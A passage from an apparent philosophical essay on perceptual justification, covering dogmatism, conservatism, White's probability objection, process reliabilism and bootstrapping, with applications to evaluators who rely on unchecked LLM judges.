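A conservative can reply that Sophie has an entitlement, since entitlements require no thought. But this reply doesn't answer a further argument from Silins. If part of what justifies our perceptual beliefs is independent reason to dismiss the possibility of a deceiving demon, then to hold those beliefs justifiedly we must base them partly on that reason, and it is doubtful that anyone does. Conservatives may have to say that most people, like the juror who had good evidence but relied on tea leaves, have justification for their beliefs but don't hold them justifiedly.

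Wright suggests another explanation of Sophie's case. How careful someone ought to be depends on what they can understand, so a child may innocently act on information that an adult would have to check. Perhaps Sophie's experience is enough for her only because she can't yet consider whether her eyes are working. Leite (2008), in *Immediate Warrant, Epistemic Responsibility, and Moorean Dogmatism*, draws a similar line between young children and adults. Leite accepts that experience gives both immediate warrant, but holds that adults who consciously reason from their experiences to conclusions about the world must already have satisfactory beliefs that they aren't being deceived.

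Wright's suggestion oddly implies that as Sophie grows up and learns what an illusion is, she loses her only justification for thinking that the cat is in the basket, unless she acquires something to replace it. A conservative could say that an entitlement replaces it, but would then need to explain why she didn't need one before.

### Is all observation theory-laden?

Some philosophers object that all observation is "theory-laden" and that the justification for a perceptual belief therefore always comes partly from background theory. Pryor replies that this slogan covers several claims and that a dogmatist can accept most of them.

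The dogmatist can accept that background beliefs matter to perception in several ways, and only has to deny that they help to provide the *prima facie* justification itself. Pryor doubts that there is any good argument that they do. Background beliefs can affect experience, since someone who takes an object to be a carrot is likely to see it as more orange than they otherwise would. But sunglasses affect experience too, and they don't justify beliefs. Background beliefs can also defeat perceptual justification, as when someone believes that the lighting makes everything look redder than it is, which is why the justification is only *prima facie*. Finally, a person may need some beliefs about how objects behave in order to have the concept of solidity, and so to think that the table is solid, but it doesn't follow that those beliefs help to justify thinking so.

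The sunglasses reply is harder to accept when the influence is a desire. Tucker, in *If Dogmatists Have a Problem with Cognitive Penetration, You Do Too*, describes Wishful Willy, who wants gold so much that a yellow object looks to him like a gold nugget. Pryor's thesis seems to imply that this experience gives Willy some justification for thinking he has found gold, which is hard to believe. Conservatives have this problem too, because Willy may have excellent general reasons for trusting his eyes and no idea that his wishes are affecting them.

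### White's probability objection

The proof that raised a problem for Wright's entitlements comes from White's *Problems for Dogmatism* (2006), which uses it against Pryor. Suppose a woman is about to look at a wall. She thinks it may be red, or white with a red light shining on it, or something else that wouldn't look red. She gives these possibilities the probabilities in the middle column. Then she looks, and the wall looks red.

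| Possibility | Before looking | After the wall looks red |
|---|---|---|
| The wall is red | 0.30 | 0.857 |
| The wall is white, under red light | 0.05 | 0.143 |
| Anything else | 0.65 | 0 |

Let *E* be the claim that the wall looks red to her, and let *H* be the trick, the white wall under red light. The argument runs as follows:

- By Bayes' theorem, Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*H*) × Pr(*E* | *H*) / Pr(*E*).
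- If the trick is real, the wall is certain to look red, so Pr(*E* | *H*) = 1. That leaves Pr(*H* | *E*) = Pr(*H*) / Pr(*E*).
- Pr(*E*) can't be more than 1, so dividing by it can't make Pr(*H*) smaller. Here Pr(*E*) = 0.30 + 0.05 = 0.35, and 0.05 / 0.35 ≈ 0.143.
- The probability that there is *no* trick therefore can't go up. It falls from 0.95 to 0.857.

Looking has made the woman much more confident that the wall is red, but less confident that nobody is tricking her. Her confidence that there is no trick fell because looking ruled out "anything else", to which she had given a probability of 0.65, and none of those cases involved a trick.

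If the wall is red, it isn't white under red light, so a dogmatist would seem able to look at the wall, conclude that it is red, and infer that there is no trick. White objects that the experience that was supposed to justify this inference makes it less probable that there is no trick. By the same reasoning as for Wright's entitlements, the woman can become 0.9 confident that the wall is red only if she was already more than 0.9 confident that there was no trick. White concludes that her experience can justify her belief only if she has independent justification for dismissing the trick.

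Wright reports a related objection from Stephen Schiffer about where the starting probabilities come from. If the woman had started with a probability of 0.05 for a red wall and 0.30 for the trick, the same experience would have left her only 0.143 confident that the wall was red. Yet she might have had no evidence about the lighting in either case. If dogmatists say that she may believe the wall is red whatever her starting probabilities, they contradict the laws of probability. If they say that a rational person would have given the trick a low probability to begin with, they seem to need a reason for dismissing tricks in advance, which is what conservatives require.

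Christopher Peacocke has replied that outright belief is more fundamental than degrees of confidence, and that a person may have no attitude to the likelihood of an illusion. Wright finds this unhelpful because, if permission to believe that the wall is red has no bearing on how likely the belief is to be true, it doesn't answer a sceptic who says we are as likely to be wrong as right.

### Changing the rules of probability

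Some dogmatists have responded to White by revising the theory of probability he relies on. Moretti's *In defence of dogmatism* describes three such proposals.

In a later manuscript, Pryor considers people who can imagine a trick but have no information about it. Such a person can have little confidence that there is a trick and also little confidence that there isn't. Their confidence might be 0.1 and 0.3 respectively (invented figures), with 0.6 left uncommitted. Seeing a red-looking wall could then move some of the uncommitted part to "no trick". This account requires giving up the standard rule that confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial always total 1.

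Brian Weatherson replaces single probabilities with imprecise ones, which we can think of as ranges. This isn't enough by itself, because White's calculation applies to each probability in the range, so the whole range for "no trick" would still fall. Weatherson therefore also replaces the usual rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

Peter Kung accepts the probabilities but reinterprets confirmation so that evidence can confirm a claim without making it more probable. Most people would find that hard to accept. If the wall's looking red makes a trick more likely, it seems a poor reason to believe there is no trick.

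Silins regards this kind of revision as a last resort. A dogmatist who proposes new rules needs a reason for them beyond rescuing dogmatism.

### Moretti: an experience is not a belief about an experience

Moretti keeps the rules of probability but denies that White's calculation describes the dogmatist's evidence. White's *E* is the proposition "it appears to me that the wall is red", and the calculation shows what happens when someone becomes certain of it. But dogmatists think the experience itself justifies the belief that the wall is red, whether or not the person has any beliefs about the experience. The experience represents the wall as red, which is incompatible with the trick. So Moretti thinks the experience supports "no trick", even though the belief that one is having the experience counts against it.

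White and Silins both think that an experience should have the same force whether or not the person notices it. It would be strange if people could improve their justification by not paying attention to their own minds.

Moretti answers that reflecting on an experience removes the justification it gave for full belief. Suppose a man with his eyes shut is facing one wall, chosen at random, of a square room. He knows that two walls are red and two are white, and that a hidden red light is shining on one of the white ones. The probability that he isn't facing the red-lit wall is 3/4. He opens his eyes and the wall looks red, which gives him *prima facie* justification for fully believing that it is red and that it isn't the red-lit one. Then he reflects that the wall *appears* red to him. Three of the four walls would appear red and two of those are red, so the probability that this wall is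 red is 2/3, and so is the probability that it isn't the red-lit one. This calculation overrides the justification from his experience, and he is no longer justified in fully believing either claim.

Moretti acknowledges that this limits dogmatism. Adults can and should reflect on their experiences, so the people who argue with sceptics seem to lose their immediate justification. Immediate justification would still explain how small children, and perhaps animals, have justified beliefs. Adults would also keep it when they don't know enough to work out the probabilities. Dogmatists may say this is true of demons, because nobody has evidence about how common they are. But some philosophers think we can assign a starting probability to a hypothesis by judging how well it explains things. If they are right, adults can work out the probabilities after all, and dogmatism probably has no force against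 the sceptic. Moretti leaves the question open.

### Silins's middle position

Silins accepts White's calculation and instead gives up the claim that the woman's experience justifies her in believing that there is no trick. He still holds that the experience immediately justifies her in believing that the wall is red. Her justification for believing that there is no trick is separate, and she could have had it without ever looking at the wall.

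Whenever the woman's experience justifies her belief about the wall, she also has independent justification for dismissing the trick. This sounds like conservatism, but her belief about the wall doesn't rest on that independent justification. Silins points out that anyone who is justified in believing that they see a hand is also justified in believing that all hands are hands, but the trivial justification contributes nothing to the other.

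Silins suggests that the two may go together because they have a common cause. Suppose that people are justified by default in dismissing a trick unless they have a reason to suspect one. Everyone agrees that such a reason would also defeat the justification that comes from looking. People would then have both justifications until they acquired a reason to suspect a trick, which would defeat both.

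Moretti isn't persuaded. White's calculation shows that the woman's earlier confidence in "no trick" must be higher than her later confidence in "red", and Moretti thinks the natural explanation is that her confidence in "red" rests on her confidence in "no trick". But the same relation holds in a case that Wright describes for a different purpose. Somebody is about to draw a ball from a bag containing two red snooker balls, two of other colours and the white cue ball. The probability of a red is 0.4, and the probability that the ball won't be the cue ball is 0.8. We then learn that it won't be one of the two other colours. Both probabilities become about 0.67, so our confidence in a red is now lower than our earlier confidence that the ball wouldn't be the cue ball. Yet it doesn't rest on that earlier confidence, since both come from knowing what was in the bag. White's inequality is therefore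 compatible with Silins's view, though it doesn't prove it.

On Silins's view, dogmatism loses most of its usefulness against the sceptic. Pryor held that people could have perceptual justification even if they had nothing else to appeal to, and on Silins's view that may be false. Silins also has no new account of how we are justified in dismissing tricks and demons, and expects one of the conservatives' accounts to be correct. These limits are reasonable to accept for someone who wants to know how experience justifies beliefs, but anyone who hoped to avoid the conservative's problems will still have to solve them.

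### "I do not need to have a view about that"

Wright's main objection concerns what people may say about their beliefs. In one example, a woman believes something because a stranger told her. When someone asks whether she thinks it reasonable to believe strangers on such matters, she replies, "I do not need to have a view about that." She says she is justified because the stranger told her and she has no reason to think him untruthful. Wright considers this irresponsible, and thinks it would be just as bad if she gave the same answer about trusting her eyes. The evaluator who had "no idea" whether the judge was any good but reported its figure of 600 was in much the same position.

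Dogmatists can answer that they were describing what it takes to *have* justification, and that claiming to have it may take more. Wright replies that dogmatists then have no answer to a sceptic who challenges our right to claim knowledge. The dogmatists' distinction also fits badly with the case of Sophie. If someone asks her where the cat is, she may say that she *knows* Tabitha is in her basket, and this claim seems as reasonable as the belief, although she has no view about her eyes. If dogmatists rely on our judgements about Sophie, they can't easily say that claiming knowledge always requires a view about the source.

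Wright's second case is a trial of a new drug that temporarily inverts people's experience of colour. Half the volunteers have taken the drug and half a placebo, and nobody knows who has which. A volunteer who sees a wall that looks red shouldn't conclude that it is red. But they have no more reason to think that their colour vision is faulty than that it is working. If only a reason to *disbelieve* that their vision is working could defeat their justification for believing the wall is red, they would still have that justification.

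Dogmatists should therefore say that a reason to *suspect* a fault is enough. The volunteer has such a reason, and someone who has heard nothing about any drug does not. Wright challenges dogmatists to explain why this matters, since both people ought to be undecided about whether their eyes are working. Conservatives can easily say that neither has the independent warrant they need, unless the second person has an entitlement that the news of the trial would remove. For dogmatists, it has to matter that the volunteer's uncertainty comes from evidence while the other person's comes from having none. Pryor's later proposal represents this difference by saying that the volunteer should be 0.5 confident that their vision is faulty and 0.5 confident that it isn't, whereas an uninformed person can have low confidence in both. This gives the new rules some of the independent support that Silins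 asked for, although it doesn't show that ignorance is a good enough basis for belief.

### Which beliefs does experience justify?

Nobody should be a dogmatist about everything. Wright's examples include a patient who jumps howling out of the dentist's chair and a Geiger counter that starts clicking rapidly. It would be absurd to infer from the howl alone that the patient isn't faking, or from the clicks alone that the counter isn't broken. Wright also discusses the worry that dogmatists could use their own eyesight to compile a track record showing that it is reliable, but thinks they have a good answer to this version of the problem.

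Pryor limits the view to "perceptually basic" propositions, which we seem to see are true, but not by seeming to see that something else is true. "There is a light ahead" is probably basic, but "There is a policeman ahead" is not, because we see that it is true by seeing a figure in a blue coat and knowing how the police dress. Pryor doesn't say how far the class extends, but allows that training may enlarge it, so that an art historian might simply see that a painting is expressionist.

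Wright thinks the class of perceptually basic beliefs is much smaller than Pryor needs. Pryor accepts that if a perceptually basic belief is false, the person must have misperceived something. But a person who looks at a good plastic hand correctly sees something that looks like a hand. The mistake is believing that it is one. Likewise, the white wall under red light really does look red. By this test, experience would immediately justify only beliefs such as "here is something that looks like a hand". To get from there to "here is a hand", we would need some warrant for thinking that things are generally as they look, as the conservative claims.

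McGrath raises the opposite worry, that the class of beliefs immediately justified by experience may be too large. When someone without perfect pitch hears middle C, their experience represents that pitch, since an A would sound different to them. But they have no justification for believing that the note is a C, so experiences don't justify everything they represent. They seem instead to justify the beliefs that the person is disposed to form directly on having them. In that case it is hard to exclude beliefs such as "that is a Granny Smith apple" or "that is an iPad", which most shoppers form just as directly as "that is green". McGrath concludes that all such beliefs rest on reasons about how the thing looks, and so are not immediately justified.

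### Two conceptions of perceptual justification

Wright (2024), in *Perceptual Justification*, is more conciliatory than in earlier work on the subject. Any attempt to find something out depends on many conditions, which Wright divides into lemmas, for which a responsible person needs positive evidence, and props, which they may take for granted. A physicist needs reason to believe that the laboratory's apparatus is up to standard, but may take for granted that its manufacturers haven't conspired to ruin school experiments. Which conditions count as lemmas can depend on how much it matters to get the right answer. In ordinary life, Wright says, we treat all the conditions for simple perceptual beliefs as props until something suggests otherwise, which makes us all dogmatists in practice.

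Wright still denies that this settles how we ought to think. Once people claim to be justified, props turn into lemmas. A man reads the time from a clock tower, and a companion asks whether he is assuming that his eyes are working. It would be absurd for him to deny it. The sensible answer is "Well yes, of course", and Wright thinks we then owe some explanation of why the assumption is acceptable. He again argues that checking must stop somewhere, and compares an inquiry that had checked all its own conditions to a queue in which everyone was at the front.

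The discussion so far assumes, as Pryor does, that an experience justifies a belief in the same way whether or not the person is really perceiving their surroundings. Wright compares this internalist conception with an externalist one, in which the justifying state is a real relation between the person and their surroundings. If a demon gives someone perfectly convincing experiences, an internalist would say that the victim is as justified as we are, while an externalist would say that the victim has no perceptual evidence and at best an excuse for believing what they do.

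Wright doubts that the victim's case can settle the dispute. The victim can keep their beliefs in harmony with their experience or avoid believing falsehoods about their surroundings, but they can't do both. People who care more about managing beliefs well will call the victim justified, and people who care more about getting the truth will not. Wright also doesn't think either conception of justification gives us an advantage over the sceptic. When we claim to be perceiving the world, we assume that we aren't in the victim's position, and a sceptic can ask internalists and externalists alike what right we have to assume this.

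## The externalist: permission where the method is in fact valid

Most people who know that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 have forgotten how they found out. They couldn't defend the belief if someone challenged it, but it seems no less justified than when they first read the date in a good book. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, uses forgotten evidence as a typical case of a belief that is justified although the believer can't show that it is. On this view, a belief is justified by how it came about. The believer doesn't need to know that history, or that beliefs with such a history are usually true.

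### Process reliabilism

Goldman reaches this view by asking what bad ways of forming beliefs have in common. Wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning and hasty generalisation all produce many false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. Goldman proposes that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. Justification comes in degrees, so someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing that it is one than someone who glimpses one from far away. Goldman doesn't say exactly how reliable a process must be, but it needn't be perfect.

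Reasoning and memory need separate treatment, because even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if the premises are false. The theory therefore has two parts:

- If a process doesn't start from other beliefs, as when someone simply sees something, its results are justified if it is reliable.
- If a process does start from other beliefs, its results are justified if those beliefs are justified and the process is *conditionally* reliable, meaning that it usually produces true beliefs from true ones.

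Goldman admits in a note that a series of fairly reliable processes can be very unreliable. If each of five steps is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. He replies that his theory describes our ordinary idea of justification, which took shape before anyone noticed this problem. An evaluator who has one model summarise transcripts, another grade the summaries and a third write up the grades would want a stricter rule.

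In William Alston's version, a belief is justified if it rests on an adequate ground, such as an experience, even if the believer doesn't know that the ground is adequate. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), Alston says that a type of ground can justify a type of belief only if forming such beliefs on such grounds is reliable in the situations we normally encounter. But he doesn't think that every conceivable reliable way of forming beliefs would justify them.

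Laurence BonJour argued that a perceptual belief is justified only if the person is also justified in thinking that beliefs of that kind are generally true. Alston replies that this requirement leads to a regress. If an experience isn't enough without a justified belief that such experiences are a good guide, then the experience and that belief together shouldn't be enough without a further justified belief that the *combination* is a good guide, and so on. At some point a condition must justify a belief simply by being met, and Alston sees no reason why the experience alone can't be that condition.

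This is a good reply to someone who makes BonJour's demand of every source, but not to an evaluator who makes it only of LLM judges. An externalist who wants to exempt LLM judges from it needs another argument.

### Two evaluators with the same evidence

A dogmatist who extended the view to judges would have to treat the two evaluators with unchecked judges alike if they had the same information. Alston would treat their beliefs differently, because only the first evaluator has an accurate judge, whose acceptance is a reliable sign of a good answer.

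The implications of Goldman's 1979 theory are less clear. With some hesitation, Goldman counts only events inside the believer's nervous system as part of the belief-forming process. Both evaluators do the same thing inside their heads, which is to read a number and believe it. If the process is "believing what an unchecked grading program reports", it is equally reliable for both.

An externalist might instead describe the first evaluator's process as "believing whatever *this* judge reports". But Goldman considers the similar process of inferring that something is true whenever the Pope says so. He doesn't think we would regard the resulting beliefs as justified, even if the Pope were infallible and the process never failed. He suggests counting only processes that can start from beliefs with any content, which excludes a rule about the Pope and seems to exclude a rule about one particular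 judge. The idea that an evaluator may believe a judge simply because the judge is in fact valid is therefore closer to Alston's view than to Goldman's.

### The clairvoyant

BonJour's best-known objection to externalism is the case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects. Norman has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance, or for thinking that he has it. One day his clairvoyance gives him the true belief that the president is in New York. Most people think that this belief isn't justified, since from Norman's point of view it might as well be a hunch. In *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, Rabinowitz (2006) takes such cases to indicate that reliability isn't sufficient for justification.

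The evaluator with an accurate but unchecked judge is somewhat like Norman. The evaluator knows where the figure of 600 came from, while Norman doesn't know where his belief came from, but neither knows whether the source is reliable.

Externalists usually respond by adding a condition about defeaters. Goldman's example is Jones, whose parents tell him a convincing but false story that he had amnesia when he was seven and later developed false memories of that time. Jones ignores them and goes on believing his memories, which are genuine. Goldman agrees that Jones isn't justified. Requiring Jones to believe that his memory is reliable wouldn't help, because he may believe this out of stubbornness. Requiring him to have formed that belief reliably would wrongly exclude small children and animals, who have no beliefs about where their beliefs come from. Goldman instead requires that the person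 have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had used it too. Jones fails this condition because he could and should have taken account of what his parents told him.

This condition applies to Norman only if he already has information that ought to make him suspicious. BonJour says Norman has no evidence about clairvoyance, but an externalist can reply that any adult knows roughly how people find out where presidents are, and should wonder about a conviction that has no apparent source. Similarly, an evaluator who has read about common faults in LLM judges must take them into account. But Goldman's condition doesn't require the evaluator to collect human grades, because it covers only the use of evidence people already have.

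### The careful thinker who is deceived

An evaluator might check a judge carefully and still be wrong about it. Suppose they hire people to grade a large sample, and the grades agree with the judge's 95% of the time. But the graders have secretly copied the judge's verdicts, and the judge is inaccurate. Goldman can still say the evaluator is justified in trusting the judge, because believing the results of a careful comparison is generally a reliable process, even though it failed here.

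The demon's victim is a harder case, because process reliabilism seems to imply that the victim's perceptual beliefs are unjustified, however carefully the victim reasons. Goldman doesn't discuss the victim, but he does discuss a benevolent demon who makes wishful thinking come true, and he offers two ways to deny that wishful thinking would then justify beliefs. We could judge a process only by its reliability in surroundings that nobody has manipulated, or only by its reliability in the actual world. Either change would also allow the victim's beliefs to be justified, because perception is reliable in ordinary surroundings.

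These changes weaken the link between justification and truth that made the theory attractive, since the victim's perceptual beliefs are now justified by a process that never works where the victim is. Goldman goes further, suggesting that we call a belief justified because we *believe* the process behind it is reliable, whether or not it is. That may be a good account of how people use the word, but it makes no difference to it whether the evaluator's judge is in fact valid.

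Alston instead distinguishes two senses of "justified". Someone who observes under persistently abnormal conditions, and can't discover this, may have done everything we could reasonably ask. Such a person is justified in the sense of being blameless, but their beliefs don't have reliable grounds. This also seems the better way to describe the case of the dishonest graders, where the evaluator is blameless but the figures are still unreliable.

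*Recent Work on Epistemic Entitlement* (Graham and Pedersen 2020) describes a third version of externalism, Tyler Burge's. In his view, a perceptual belief is warranted if it comes from a capacity that is working normally and is reliable in normal conditions. So when an unusual illusion fools a person with good eyesight, their belief is still warranted. This view is harder to apply to an LLM judge, because people use the same judge for many kinds of grading and nobody has settled which conditions are normal for it.

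### "If it is valid, you may use it"

Alston later conceded that this kind of theory has limited use. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) reports that he held that people can justifiably conclude from the past record of perception that it is reliable, even though they must use perception to establish the record. By 2006 he had admitted that this doesn't help anyone tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. Someone unsure about a source learns only that *if* it is reliable, an argument of this kind can show that it is.

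Fernández Vargas (2018), in *The 'Conditional Position Problem' for epistemic externalism*, argues that externalists can say only that they are justified in believing perception reliable if it is reliable. They can't establish that it is. Fernández Vargas contrasts perception with a person's arithmetic, which anyone can check with a calculator. LLM judges are like arithmetic in this respect, since a comparison with human graders can establish that a judge is reliable.

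Ernest Sosa, whose theory Fernández Vargas criticises, explains what the comparison adds by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. A belief is *apt* if it is true because of the believer's competence rather than luck. Animal knowledge requires only an apt belief, while reflective knowledge also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt. An evaluator who relies on a valid but unchecked judge would have at most animal knowledge, and perhaps not even that. If they chose the judge at random, their beliefs are true mainly because of the judge's competence, not their own.

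Externalists can also reply that their theory provides a standard for assessing beliefs, not a procedure for forming them. Goldman draws a comparison with act-utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if it produces at least as much net happiness as any alternative. That principle could be true even if people who tried to apply it before every act would do badly. Similarly, "sell before the price falls" correctly describes a well-timed sale but is useless as advice. An externalist can therefore say that a belief based on a valid judge is justified whether or not anyone checked the judge, and still advise evaluators to check.

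The externalist and the conservative can then give the same advice about judges, but they still disagree about evaluators who don't follow it. Suppose someone tests the first evaluator's judge a year later and finds that it was accurate all along. An externalist like Alston can say that the evaluator's beliefs were justified from the start, while a conservative would say that the evaluator was lucky.

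### Following the right rules without believing in them

In *Normative Externalism*, Brian Weatherson defends a more general externalism about standards. He holds that what matters is whether people conform to the correct rules of action and belief, not to the rules they think correct, even if they are rational to think so. Russell (2020) explains and criticises this view in a review of the book.

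Weatherson's main argument begins with Robespierre, who followed his own principles and sent many people to the guillotine. Few would say that following his principles was the most important thing for him to do. An internalist might reply that people should follow only principles that are *rational* to accept. Weatherson thinks this reply leads to a dilemma. If a principle is rational whenever it fits a person's other beliefs, a consistent fanatic's principles still count as rational. If it is rational only when the evidence supports it, the internalist has adopted an external standard.

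Russell thinks this overlooks a third possibility, that people should do the best they can with the evidence they have and ought to have. Robespierre would fail that test because he ignored the evidence available to him.

Weatherson's view doesn't imply that validity is enough to justify relying on a judge. The conservative's rule might be correct, in which case an evaluator who trusts an unchecked judge breaks it, even if they have never heard of it. If the correct rule is more permissive, an evaluator who trusts the judge does nothing irrational, even if they think they are being careless. Weatherson accepts a similar result for Aki, calling her a paragon of rationality when she believes a friend who tells her that the Detroit Tigers won, even though she has been persuaded that nobody should ever believe testimony.

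The view is less convincing where people have evidence that their own reasoning is unreliable. In one example, a trustworthy friend tells Milica that he saw someone they both know at the mall. She then learns that she has taken a drug that makes most people very bad at processing testimony. Weatherson says she need not become less confident, because the drug is no reason to think her friend is unreliable. Russell objects that she can no longer trust her understanding of his words, so learning about the drug undermines her belief just as evidence against him would. Russell's objection seems right, and it applies to evaluators too. An evaluator who learns that they have been misreading the judge's scores should stop relying on their reading, however good the judge is.

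### Which method is the judge?

Process reliabilism assumes that each belief comes from a process with a definite degree of reliability. The generality problem is that a process can be described in many ways, and its reliability may depend on the description. Alston mentions a person who believes there is a tree in front of them because it looks that way. This is a belief about a tree, about a nearby tree, and about the person's immediate surroundings, and beliefs of these three kinds may not be true equally often. Goldman points out that a description could even be so narrow that it fits only one belief, in which case the process, judged by actual results, would be either perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable.

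Suppose (the figures are invented) that a judge is right about 92% of short factual answers and 61% of long transcripts, and that the evaluator needs a method that is right at least 80% of the time. The judge has just accepted a long transcript. Whether the evaluator is relying on a good enough method depends on how we describe it:

| Description of the method | Right | Good enough? |
|---|---|---|
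| This judge, on a workload of 80% short answers | 85.8% | Yes |
| This judge, on a workload of 80% long transcripts | 67.2% | No |
| This judge, on long transcripts | 61% | No |
| This judge, on this one transcript | 0% or 100% | Depends on the transcript |

The first two rows are averages of 92% and 61%, weighted by the share of each kind of material. They differ even though the judge is the same, so an evaluator could make a bad method look good by including more short answers. Adding them can't make the verdict on this transcript any more trustworthy.

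*Epistemic Circularity and Transmission Failure* adopts a solution like one Alston proposed in 1995, identifying the process by its type of input, the content of the resulting belief and how it works. This favours the third row, because a long transcript and a short answer are different types of input. It doesn't fully solve the problem, since "long transcript" is itself a broad type. The judge might do better on transcripts in English or worse on those about tax.

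A sensible rule is to divide the material wherever the error rate changes, and to stop when further divisions would not separate different error rates. The evaluator then has at least two methods, one for short answers and one for long transcripts, and only the first is good enough. Applying the rule requires reference labels, and narrow categories soon have too few. With 100 labelled transcripts, an observed rate of 61% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, but with ten the standard error is about 15 points.

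Conservatives have a similar problem, because evidence that the judge does well on short answers may not justify trusting it on transcripts. But they can at least ask what material the evidence covers. An externalist who says validity is enough must specify which description of the method determines whether it is valid, even when nobody has collected any evidence.

### Computational reliabilism

Juan Durán and Nico Formanek introduced computational reliabilism in 2018 to explain how people can be justified in believing the results of computer simulations that nobody can follow step by step. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends it to machine learning. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that its outputs are true most of the time. Its makers must also have built and maintained it with the help of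 "reliability indicators", which cover:

- technical performance, such as low error rates and validation against independent data;
- scientific practice, such as the use of established theories and expert knowledge;
- social scrutiny, such as debate, testing and replication by other researchers.

Taken literally, "most of the time" includes the judge that is right about 61% of transcripts. If 70% of the transcripts are acceptable, an evaluator could do better by accepting them all. Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. According to Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025), Paul Humphreys thinks that egregious errors count against an algorithm's reliability however rare they are. A judge that is right about 92% of answers might still lose an evaluator's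 trust by giving full marks to a blank answer.

Durán's own example suggests that accuracy isn't enough. In 2016 Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network to distinguish criminals from non-criminals using about 1,850 ID photos. Given one photo from each group, it would rank the two correctly about 95% of the time (an area under the ROC curve of 0.954). When they retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that it had originally found some real difference between the two sets of photos. Durán nevertheless denies that the network's output could justify believing that someone is a criminal, however accurately it sorts photos, because it has no connection with what researchers know about crime.

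The network is rather like Norman the clairvoyant. If Durán objects that it would do badly on other photos, the problem is only that it is unreliable, and Goldman could agree. But if the objection would still apply to a network that was right about everyone, reliability isn't enough, and the believer also needs support from background knowledge.

It is also unclear whether users must know about the reliability indicators. Careful testing may improve an algorithm, which benefits users even if they have never heard of the testing. A record of the testing can also be evidence that the algorithm is reliable, but only for people who have the record. Durán's definition suggests the first role, but elsewhere in the chapter Durán says that people get justification by *identifying* the indicators, which suggests the second.

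Schmidt and Blatt think the theory brings back the demand for evidence, since Durán and Formanek require people to give explicit reasons for thinking the process reliable. They welcome this, because people who have to decide whether to trust a system can't see from the outside whether it is reliable. They also argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. In one of their examples, a police officer uses a radiation map from a robot designed to detect radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this limitation may wrongly conclude that a contaminated laboratory is safe, while a trained officer with the same map would not. Since most users can't assess such systems themselves, Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them.

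The most recent version of the theory relies on evidence even more explicitly. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss complementarity, in which a person and an AI system make fewer or smaller errors together than either makes alone. If the person is wrong in 45% of cases, the system in 40% and the two together in 38%, they have achieved complementarity but are still wrong too often for most purposes. Ferrario and colleagues therefore treat complementarity as only one of several indicators of reliability. They describe past instances of it as evidence that helps patients, managers and regulators decide when to accept a result, and they propose a checklist of what to report.

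Measuring complementarity requires knowing the right answers in past cases. When those answers come from an independent source, the record gives people the kind of prior justification that conservatives ask for. Neither computational reliabilism nor conservatism requires users to understand how the algorithm works.

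## Can a method be used to check itself?

A record of past successes is good evidence that a method is valid when the right answers come from a source other than the method. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who takes the right answers from the method she is checking. As Barnett tells the story, her car's fuel gauge is reliable, but she has no reason to think so and no other way to find out how much fuel there is. On the first day the gauge reads "full", so Roxanne believes that the tank is full, and because she can also see what the gauge reads, she infers that the reading is correct. On the second day the gauge reads "¼", and she concludes that the tank is a quarter full and the gauge was right again. After ten days the gauge has a perfect record, and she concludes that it is reliable.

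Philosophers call this procedure bootstrapping, and most agree that it gives Roxanne no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable. A theory that approves of bootstrapping makes it too easy to learn whether a source is reliable, an objection known as the problem of easy knowledge.

Real drivers, unlike Roxanne, can usually check their fuel gauge independently. Bondy, in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure*, points out that a gauge passes such a check whenever its reading falls during a drive and rises after a visit to the petrol station. To remove these checks, Bondy suggests imagining a family car that Roxanne never drives but switches on every day to look at the fuel level.

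### Why externalists and dogmatists both have a problem

Roxanne uses three valid methods: the gauge, deduction and induction. *Method Coherence and Epistemic Circularity* explains why this is awkward for externalists who think using a valid method is enough to justify a belief. By their standard, her beliefs about the fuel are justified, and so is everything she infers from them. They can't object that she never checked the gauge, because they deny that she had to.

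Dogmatists who limit their view to perception can reply that Roxanne was never permitted to believe the gauge. But Stewart Cohen pointed out in 2002 that the same reasoning works with any source that people are permitted to believe before they have reason to think it reliable. Suppose a woman looks at ten coloured cards. The first looks red to her, so she believes that it is red. She also notices that it looks red, and infers that her eyes were right. After she does the same with the other nine, her colour vision has a perfect record. If experience alone justifies her beliefs about the cards, it is hard to say what is wrong with the rest of her reasoning.

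### Barnett's four steps

Many philosophers want to approve of Roxanne's first belief and reject her last. Barnett sets out the reasoning in four steps to show how difficult this is:

1. Roxanne is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full.
2. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge was correct that day.
3. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge made no errors in ten days.
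4. If so, she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable.

Someone who accepts the first step but not the conclusion must deny one of the others.

Denying step 2 conflicts with closure, the principle that if a person is justified in believing something, and can tell that something else follows from it, they also have justification for believing what follows. That justification need not come from the inference. For instance, a person who sees a red wall may need separate grounds for thinking that it isn't a white wall under red light. But Roxanne has no separate grounds for thinking that the gauge was correct. Anyone who denies step 2 must therefore hold that she is justified in believing that the gauge reads "full" and that the tank is full, yet has no justification for believing that the reading is correct. Disbelieving that it is correct, or suspending judgement, seems no better.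 One could reply that none of the three attitudes is justified, so Roxanne can't have a justified attitude to the question whatever she does. Barnett reports that Pryor favoured this option in conversation.

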